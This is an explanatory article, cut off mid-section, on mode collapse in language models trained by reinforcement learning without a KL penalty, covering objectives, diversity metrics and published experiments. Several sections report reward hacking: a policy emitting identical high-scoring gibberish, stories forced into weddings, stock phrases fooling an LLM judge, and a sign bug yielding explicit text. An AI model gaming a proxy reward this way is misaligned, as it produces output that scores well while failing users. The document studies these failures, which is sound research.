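# Mode collapse and formulaic responses when a language model is trained on a fixed reward without a KL penalty

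## Training a language model on a score

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its probability on a few responses or response patterns. It tends to appear when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to maximise a fixed score, because the responses drift towards whatever wording scores highest, whether or not it helps the user. Developers usually limit this drift with a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the score the further the model moves from a frozen copy of its starting point.

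A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole response $y$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A program writes a response by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt normally give different texts. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses to each prompt is called a *policy*. Here, the policy $\pi$ is the language model being trained.

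### From human comparisons to a reward

Preference training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate good responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study, used models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary written by its author.

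Labelers then read a post and two candidate summaries and picked the better one, and the team released 64,832 of these judgments. The team asked for choices instead of scores because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had found, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, that labelers struggled to score single texts consistently.

The comparisons serve to fit a reward model, a second network that gives a prompt and response a single number, $r(x,y)$. If $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected, training minimises

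$$\text{loss}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts a gap in reward into the predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent and a loss of 0.69, while a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent and a loss of 0.13. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps, and so the loss, unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point so that the human-written summaries had an average reward of 0.

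Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores each complete response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with better-than-expected scores more probable. The common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps each update small. Many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started, so the KL penalty is a separate safeguard that measures the policy's distance from that starting point.

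Training with a reward model takes far fewer human judgments than asking people to rate every response. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled responses but needed only 60,000 human comparisons for summarisation and 5,000 for simple changes of style. However, the policy then trains on a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. The human judgments behind that score are also noisy. In the 2020 summarisation work, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time.

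Developers can refit the reward model as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues did so 19 times during their summarisation runs, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same loop of new feedback and further refinement. Between refits, though, the policy is still trained on a fixed reward.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, part of an openly released model family. Its main versions go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as whether a final answer is correct. The Olmo developers ran that last stage without a KL penalty.

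### The objective with and without the penalty

Without a penalty, the policy maximises expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, $x\sim\mathcal{D}$ means a prompt drawn from it, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means a response sampled from the policy. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over those draws. The penalised objective, which *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives as the standard form, subtracts one term:

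$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, usually the supervised one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference model. In practice the algorithm applies the penalty to each sampled response, replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which gives the same objective on average. Other regularisers are possible, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) includes a general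 regulariser in its account of the method, with a divergence penalty as one option.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$$

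Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The reference model has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. The policy's entropy is $0.9\times0.105+0.1\times2.303=0.325$ nats, and a policy that always gave A would have an entropy of zero. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it is the effective number of equally likely options. It is 2 for the reference model, 1.38 for the policy and 1 after total collapse.

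KL divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, over responses drawn from the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368\text{ nats}$$

With $\beta=0.05$, the value Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used throughout *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, the penalty for the drift lowers expected reward by 0.018. The reward falls by 0.029 each time response A appears, because A is now more common than it was at the start, and rises by 0.080 each time response B appears, because B is now rarer.

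KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference model, not how varied its outputs are. If the reference model had also put 0.9 on A, the policy above would have a KL divergence of zero and the same low entropy of 0.325. If the policy then swapped the probabilities, putting 0.9 on B, its entropy would stay the same, but its KL divergence would rise to 1.76 nats. A KL penalty therefore keeps a policy near the reference model, and how much variety that preserves depends on how much the reference model had.

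### Two kinds of lost variety

Real prompts have far more than two possible responses, and many of them are rewordings of each other. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) handles this by grouping responses into modes, for instance all the solutions that follow one line of reasoning, and adding up the probability inside each:

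$$P(\mathcal{M})=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{M}}\pi(y)$$

Mode collapse means nearly all of the policy's probability mass is on one or a few modes. A collapsed policy may never repeat itself word for word, because a single mode can include thousands of phrasings.

Responses to a single prompt can lose their variety. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave 15 commercial models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river.

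Variety can also disappear across prompts, when answers to unrelated questions share a template, such as the same opening compliment or the same run of headings and closing offer. Resampling one prompt will not distinguish a template from a sensible way to answer that question. A single answer reveals neither kind of loss. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who write prompts for a living or for research said that one output easily misleads. One interviewee had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand.

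Either loss of diversity can occur without the other. A model might give one fixed answer to each question while its answers to different questions have nothing in common, or it might vary its content freely inside one rigid layout. Kirk and colleagues measured the two kinds of diversity separately, drawing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the diversity of each set of 16, averaged over the prompts. Across-input diversity is the diversity of a single pool holding one response per prompt. On summarisation with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, reinforcement learning cut per-input diversity sharply compared with supervised fine-tuning, on two of their three measures. Across-input diversity fell much less. These runs included a KL penalty, so they do not show what happens without one, but the gap between the two figures is reason enough to report both.

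### What the usual measures miss

**Entropy** can be estimated from the model's own probabilities, without an outside judge, by averaging $-\ln\pi(y\mid x)$ over samples. It doesn't measure differences in meaning, so fifty rewordings of one joke can score as high as fifty different jokes. The spread at each next token also can't be used as a substitute for the spread of finished texts. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the two and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently.

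One remedy is to label the content first and take the entropy of the labels. For the time metaphors, this gave Schaeffer and colleagues an effective number of 6.2 different comparisons. But that figure depends heavily on which responses are counted. It included 132 responses that offered several metaphors, and it dropped to 1.9 among the 617 that committed to one.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) defines **distinct n-grams** as the number of different word sequences of length $n$ divided by the total number of such sequences. A related measure, self-BLEU, scores how much wording each sample shares with the others. The distinct n-gram ratio favours short outputs, so researchers often correct it for length, but no correction stops it from counting synonyms as different wording. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with its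 fully trained reasoning version on a story-writing task. The corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which alone would suggest more varied stories, but diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

That second figure comes from **embedding similarity**. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors indicates how close the texts are in meaning, with 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Knowing what counts as a high cosine is difficult. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a widely discussed study of sameness across models, treated a cosine above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Reanalysing its data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt have a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they contain different ideas, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to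 three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but less than the raw cosines indicate.

Embeddings seem even weaker at detecting templates. Two responses to different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. A template is a shared house style, which embeddings barely detect once the topics differ.

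**The number of distinct correct solutions** suits mathematics and code, where a program can discard the wrong answers. It complements pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is right. As *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out, a model can do well on pass@8 by producing the same correct solution repeatedly. However, the count also rises when a model simply gets more answers right. Someone must also decide when two solutions differ. For *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), 17 annotators judged whether pairs of correct solutions took the same approach. They agreed on 80 per cent of 80 pairs, which is workable but leaves many borderline cases. The measure can't be used for open-ended writing, which has no correct answers to count.

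Checking correctness, unlike the other measures, can separate variety lost because the model makes fewer errors from variety lost among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues attributed 38 per cent of the fall in diversity to narrowing among correct answers on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

### Where the penalty came from

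The penalty entered sequence generation through music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, had a small recurrent network, trained on 30,000 songs, that kept repeating itself: 63 per cent of its notes fell in excessively repeated stretches. They wrote a reward from rules of melody, such as staying in key and resolving leaps, knowing that the rules captured only part of what makes a tune pleasant. To keep what the network had learned from real songs, they borrowed from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pays for departing from a prior policy, and maximised

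$$\mathbb{E}[r]/c-\mathrm{KL}$$

Multiplying through by $c$ gives the penalised objective above, with $c$ in place of $\beta$. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the old ones. A comparison network trained on the rules alone drifted until the original network assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, carried the idea into conversation, with rewards based on signs of a user's pleasure such as positive sentiment and longer chats. They also split the penalty into its two parts:

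$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]+H(\pi)$$

The first part rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability, and the second, the entropy, rewards spreading probability over more responses. In the two-response example, the two parts are −0.693 and 0.325, which sum to −0.368. The team cared about the entropy part because dialogue models already had a reputation for collapsing into a few repeated replies.

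Ziegler and colleagues, citing both papers, applied the penalty when training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a reward model fitted to human preferences. They wanted it to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, labelers judged only the style of a passage, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty a year later, partly to deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode".

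## Why maximising reward alone favours a single response

### The highest-scoring policy

For a single prompt, expected reward is an average of the rewards of all possible responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Expected reward is the average reward across possible responses, weighted by the probability the policy gives each one. This average cannot exceed the highest reward, and equals it only when all the probability is on responses with that reward. So if a single response $y^*$ has the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward gives $y^*$ a probability of 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

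Suppose the best response scores 1.5 and the runner-up scores 1.0. A policy that always gives the best response averages 1.5, while one that gives the runner-up 1% of the time averages 1.495. Maximising reward therefore favours the first policy, even if the occasional alternative would be useful. When several responses tie for the top score, any split among them earns the same average reward, and which ones survive depends on the course of training.

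Korbak and colleagues stress that collapse is a separate problem from reward error and from poor exploration, meaning a failure to try enough different responses. Even if the training program sampled evenly from all possible texts, so that it never missed a good one, and the reward matched human preferences exactly, the best policy would still put all its probability on $y^*$. A better reward model changes which response scores highest, but it doesn't stop the policy from collapsing onto that response. Few people would want a model that could write only one text, even if that text were the best.

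The reward $r(x,y)$ is calculated for each response separately and does not depend on what else the policy writes. If someone asks for five opening lines for a story, five copies of the best line therefore have the highest total score, even though the person would rather have five different good lines.

No training run reaches this end point, because a language model's probabilities can approach zero but never equal it. The update rule affects how quickly a run approaches the end point and which responses become improbable first.

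### The growth equation

It helps to treat whole responses as separate options, each with its own adjustable number $z_i$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how a probability changes as the logits move:

$$\frac{d\ln p_i}{ds}=\frac{dz_i}{ds}-\sum_j p_j\frac{dz_j}{ds}$$

Here $s$ is the total step size, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates so far. The simplest rule raises each logit at a rate equal to that response's reward, so that $dz_i/ds=r_i$. Substituting this, and writing $\bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j$ for the policy's current average reward, gives

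$$\frac{dp_i}{ds}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The gap $r_i-\bar r$ is the response's advantage. A response gains probability in proportion to both its advantage and its current probability. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, take the same equation from evolutionary game theory, where it describes how strategies with above-average payoffs spread through a population.

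The solution is an exponential update:

$$p_i(s)=\frac{p_i(0)\,e^{s r_i}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{s r_j}}$$

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives this as the update for the natural policy gradient, which penalises each step by its KL divergence from the previous policy. Like PPO's small updates, these steps can still move the policy far from where it started.

Under exponential updates, the odds between two responses change by a factor of $e^{s(r_i-r_j)}$, where $s$ is the total step size and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the responses' rewards. Any reward gap therefore eventually leads to collapse, but a smaller gap takes longer. A gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 100 after a total step size of 9.2, while a gap of 0.01 needs 460.

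### A worked example

In this example, a prompt has four possible responses. Three are ordinary answers, with starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. The fourth is a template with a starting probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1.5. The table also shows the effective number of responses and, in the last column, the template's share under an ordinary policy gradient.

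| Total step size | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Template | Effective number | Template, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 | 10% |
| 1 | 39% | 29% | 16% | 16% | 3.7 | 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 4% | 61% | 2.8 | 14% |
| 10 | 3% | 2% | 0.2% | 95% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.97% | 1.0 | 55% |

The average reward starts at 1.01, so answers 1 and 2 are almost average and their probabilities hardly change at first. The template has an advantage of 0.49, and the probability it gains early on comes mostly from answer 3. As the template becomes more likely, its higher reward raises the average, which reaches 1.30 by a total step size of 5. Answers 1 and 2 are then 0.30 below average, so their probabilities fall even though their rewards have not changed.

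The effective number of responses rises slightly before it falls, because the template started as the rarest response and its growth at first makes the distribution more even. Steady entropy early in training therefore does not rule out a template taking hold. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, treats entropy as falling by definition whenever training makes successful responses more probable, but this is true only once the successful response is common.

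Real training also works from samples, which adds a feedback loop. *What Broke & Why* describes how a narrower policy produces less varied responses, so training turns up fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set. At a total step size of 20, a batch of 64 responses has about a 2 per cent chance of including anything except the template, so training provides almost no new evidence about the alternatives after that.

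An ordinary policy gradient changes the logits in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The derivative of expected reward with respect to $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Each logit's push now contains an extra factor of $p_i$, so rare responses gain probability slowly, as Hennes and colleagues point out. The template's push starts at only a tenth of its advantage, and its probability reaches 55 per cent at a total step size of 20. The extra factor can also temporarily favour a common, fairly good response over a rarer, better one. For example, a response with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.1 gets a push of 0.05, twice that of a response with a probability of 0.05 and an advantage of 0.5.

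Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that, under ordinary gradient ascent, the probability of every option below the top reward falls to zero in the long run. Their proof assumes exact gradients and fixed rewards, so it does not guarantee that a noisy run of limited length finds the best option.

### How one template spreads across prompts

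At the point-mass optimum, the model always gives the same response to a given prompt, but that response can differ between prompts. This explains why repeated answers to one question become alike, but not why answers to unrelated questions share an opening or a layout.

In Barzdukas and colleagues' proof, each option is a whole way of answering, and its reward is averaged over all the training prompts. This favours habits that raise the reward whatever the prompt. Suppose one habit adds 0.5 to the reward on one prompt in a thousand, while a stock opening line adds 0.1 on every prompt. Their average gains are 0.0005 and 0.1, so under exponential updates the log odds of the opening line grow 200 times as fast.

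A model uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so an update on one prompt affects the others. Tomihari (2026) derives this effect in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. The network converts the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and a final layer converts that vector into a logit for each possible next token. When training rewards a token in one context, the change to the final layer also raises that token's logit in other contexts, in proportion to the inner product of the two feature vectors. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.6, this change raises the logit in the second context by 60 per cent as much as in the first.

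Feature vectors tend to point in similar directions. Tomihari found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between different samples in the openly released model Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, which is also openly released. Rewarding an opening phrase on a cooking question therefore tends to make the phrase more likely on a tax question too. This spread is not automatic or complete, because the rest of the update passes through the layers that compute the features and can be more specific to each prompt.

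In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found that one answer format came to dominate in small models they had pretrained from scratch. The pretraining data included three sets of worked maths solutions in recognisable formats, two in code and one in prose. They then trained the models with PPO on school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Within one pass through the training questions, a 150-million-parameter model wrote nearly all its answers in one of the code formats. The KL penalty in that run was weak, and removing it made little difference to performance.

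The format that was most accurate at the start usually won. In one run, 62 per cent of the initial answers used one format and 28 per cent used another, and the rarer, more accurate format took over. When the team doubled the pretraining data in the more common format, the initial split stayed similar, but the more common format won and final accuracy was lower. The growth equation with fixed rewards does not predict this. A model's accuracy in each format can change as it trains, so each format's reward is not really fixed. Model size also affected which format won, and models with a billion parameters tended to settle on prose.

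If the scorer accepts text that contains no answer, the policy can learn to produce a template instead of an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which the policy ended up producing little more than stock opening phrases.

Some templates have a rival explanation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents that reason over several turns, and found reasoning that varied from sample to sample but hardly depended on the prompt. Entropy for each prompt could stay high, so measuring it did not reveal the problem. They instead computed the probability of a piece of reasoning under each prompt in a batch of 64. If the reasoning ignores the prompt completely, the prompt that produced it gives it the highest probability only 1.6 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

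Wang and colleagues attribute templated responses to a weak reward signal. When every attempt at a prompt earns about the same reward, the reward barely changes the policy, but a KL penalty and an entropy bonus keep changing it regardless of what the prompt requires. When the team sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward's effect on the policy grew with the variance, while the effect of the other two terms stayed flat. This mechanism cannot explain templated responses in a run that uses neither term, but it does mean that such responses in a run with a KL penalty are not proof that the reward favoured them.

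### Dividing reward by probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, agree with Korbak and colleagues that the objective itself causes collapse, and they propose changing it. Their analysis concerns outcomes, meaning final results such as a particular molecule, whatever route the model took to them. Under an ordinary policy gradient, the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change as follows:

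$$\frac{d}{ds}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(r_i-\bar r)-p_j(r_j-\bar r)$$

Training reinforces an above-average outcome more strongly when it is already common, which makes it more common still and strengthens the next update. In one small test, two outcomes had the same reward, but 35 routes led to the first and 7 to the second. Under standard training, both outcomes appeared early on, but later almost all outputs led to the first, despite an entropy bonus.

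Sinha and colleagues overstate the case in places. They say the argument holds even when rewards are equal, but if every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the expected update. Among equally good outcomes, a higher starting probability matters when worse outcomes still lower the average reward, or when sampling noise shifts the probabilities. They also call collapse inevitable regardless of entropy regularisation, but an entropy bonus changes the objective, and the new optimum no longer puts all the probability on one outcome.

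Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. They add it to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose 12 of 16 responses reach one correct outcome, 4 reach another, and all receive a reward of 1. The estimated probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4, with a group average of 2. Training now discourages the common outcome and encourages the rare one until the two are equally likely.

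In theory, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

In the four-response example, this gives 23, 23, 19 and 35 per cent, so the template is still the most common response but no longer displaces the other three.

The formula needs rewards with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every reward in the example would lower the template's share to 26 per cent and put the others between 24 and 25. Reward models fitted to comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, so the target would depend on a choice unrelated to quality. A reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect avoids this problem and gives every correct outcome an equal share.

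Sinha and colleagues tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions. All the runs included a KL penalty. The measure was the share of valid solutions that appeared among the model's samples:

| Task | Standard GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
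| Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

These gains are large, but they come from small problems whose solutions can all be counted, with at most 50 training examples per task. The causal-graph figure is the best result from 15 combinations of settings. The others ranged from 18 to 42 per cent, all above the standard method but some only slightly. In a drug-design test with a small chemical language model, the number of distinct molecules with a reward above 0.8 rose from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task and from 1 to 1,478 on a harder one.

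The method is harder to apply to ordinary writing. If all 16 essays in a group differ, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number, which GRPO's usual normalisation cancels out. Someone must first decide which essays count as the same outcome, and the correction preserves variety only between outcomes. In the test with 35 and 7 routes, the corrected policy kept both outcomes but still narrowed to a few routes to each.

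### When one answer is enough

Some prompts have a single right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a way to train for varied responses, gives Albert Einstein's birthday as an example and keeps a standard mode for such questions. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a similar case for translation and summarisation, where a user may care only about the best output for a given text, which would make a point mass a reasonable goal.

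Korbak and colleagues' reply is partly about uncertainty. If a model gives one date a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, repeated sampling reveals its uncertainty. If training moves all the probability to one date, every sample gives that date, whether it is right or wrong. They note that larger models' probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 60 per cent chance are right about 60 per cent of the time. Losing this information about uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

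They also point to decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into an output. A model's most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can do better. In translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding compares many candidates and picks the one closest to the rest. For reasoning problems, self-consistency samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer.

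The decoding argument is weaker if the reward is perfect, because the collapsed policy would then give the best response every time and no decoding method could improve on it. With an imperfect reward, varied attempts can still help, but collapse harms some uses of them more than others. In the format experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a majority vote over 64 answers became about 5 per cent more accurate after training. The chance that at least one of the 64 was right fell slightly, so an automatic checker would have had fewer rare correct solutions to find.

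## What models produced when the penalty was removed

The growth equation predicts that an unpenalised policy will drift towards the highest-scoring text, but not what that text will look like. In published cases, it has ranged from strings of adverbs to fluent stories and polite refusals.

### The same gibberish for every story

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues ran the simplest test. Their policy read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and continued it for 24 tokens. The reward was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. The policy started as a GPT-2 model that the team had fine-tuned on the same collection of books. The team used versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 774 million parameters, and does not specify which produced the samples below.

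Without a KL penalty, the policy stopped continuing the stories. The team published two samples for each of three unrelated openings: a woman thinking about a man she loves, an argument about someone's clothes, and a conversation about an aircraft that exploded. All six samples were "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's average score was about +8.0, which means the classifier gave the text a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive.

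These samples show both kinds of lost variety. Repeated draws for one opening were identical, so the model's output distribution was close to the point mass that maximises expected reward. The model also produced the same string for every opening, because a sentiment score does not depend on whether the continuation fits the story.

The team also trained a policy with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, aiming for an entropy of 30 nats. Over a 24-token continuation, that averages 1.25 nats per token, or about 3.5 equally likely options at each step. This is equivalent to about 10 trillion equally likely continuations.

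The six published samples from this policy all differed, but they were still gibberish. They strung together words such as "instantly", "overwhelmingly" and "tightly", along with the names Liam and Chloe. All six included the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The average score was again about +8.0.

The first policy had low entropy, but the second had high entropy and still did not write English, so a bonus for variety would not be enough to solve the problem. An entropy bonus lacks the other half of the KL penalty, which favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. The recurring phrase also shows how a template can survive at high entropy, because the policy can vary the filler around a fixed core that earns the reward.

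With a KL penalty and the same classifier, the policy produced readable but cheerful sentences. One continuation of a passage about the chairman of a local board called him "a real hero" twice in two sentences.

### The stories that ended in weddings

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post, describes a second OpenAI policy that collapsed in a very different way. Staff had accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and it steered every story to a wedding party, whatever the opening. The transitions were usually smooth and made sense, but in at least one case the policy inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

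The evidence for this is thin. The post's author heard the story from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper who worked at OpenAI at the time, and introduces it with "It was something like this". The post includes no samples, model size or training settings, and it doesn't make clear whether the run had no KL penalty or only a weak one. The tests used only openings from a fiction dataset, and Christiano did not know of any follow-up by OpenAI. The post also carries a correction, because its main subject, the model text-davinci-002, was not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That error doesn't affect the wedding story, but it is a reason to be cautious about the post's explanations.

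One explanation from the discussion of the post is that the sentiment model was a weak predictor and was much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If so, a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation however the story began. Suppose the reward was a classifier's log odds, as in the 2019 experiment. If the classifier is 99.9 per cent sure that a wedding is positive and 99 per cent sure that a promotion is, the wedding gets a reward of 6.9 and the promotion gets 4.6. Readers might find the two scenes equally happy, but the gap of 2.3 would multiply the odds of a wedding over a promotion by 10 for every unit of total step size.

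The same explanation applies to a contrast drawn in the post. Text-davinci-002 had different stock answers for different kinds of question, while the wedding policy steered every completion toward a wedding. A reward for answering the user's request favours different text for different requests, whereas a reward for cheerfulness can favour the same text for all of them. The post suggests another possible explanation, that a policy may first acquire several stock patterns which merge as training continues, but it gives no experiment that tests this.

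### Fluent collapse and gibberish

One sample is enough to notice gibberish, but a wedding story can pass as reasonable writing, and a reader would have to see several, from different openings, to recognise the pattern. The output of an over-optimised summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained falls between the two, with a recognisable template full of odd spellings.

The two also differ greatly in KL divergence. Suppose the reference model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding. A policy that always ended with a wedding, but otherwise matched the reference model's distribution over such stories, would have a KL divergence of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. Suppose instead that the policy always writes one fixed string of 24 tokens, and the reference model gives each token a probability of one in a thousand. The KL divergence is then $24\times6.9$, or about 166 nats. In their main sentiment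 runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats. A limit of 10 nats would exclude the policy that writes only the gibberish string, but would still allow one that ends every story with a wedding.

A bug in the same project produced a better documented case of fluent collapse. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have led to incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it was trained towards whatever labelers disliked. It soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

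The pull towards natural language affects the form that collapse takes, but a policy can still settle on one subject despite it. This makes the wedding story harder to interpret, because one would expect its smooth transitions from either a run with a weak penalty or an unpenalised run that stopped early.

### Varying the strength of the penalty

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) measured how diversity changed with the strength of the penalty in *SuperHF*, which neither OpenAI case did. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a reward model trained on human preferences. Their prompts came from five datasets and included requests for help, web queries and attempts to provoke harmful answers. They scored the results with a second reward model, trained on different prompts from the first.

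The method replaces PPO with repeated imitation. The policy generates a batch of completions (16, for example), the reward model scores them, and the policy trains to imitate the best one. A KL term keeps the policy close to the starting model, but its direction is the reverse of the usual penalty's, so it averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when a policy stops producing a response. In the earlier two-response example, the usual KL divergence was 0.368 nats and could never exceed 0.693, even if the policy dropped B completely. The reversed version, which SuperHF uses, is 0.511 nats at the same point and grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero. A given weight therefore protects variety more strongly in SuperHF than in ordinary training, so weights from the two methods cannot be compared directly.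 At a weight of zero, neither method has a KL penalty, so the direction makes no difference.

The team measured similarity with METEOR, a machine translation metric that compares the wording of two texts. They applied it to pairs of completions from the same dataset, so it mainly detects wording that recurs across prompts.

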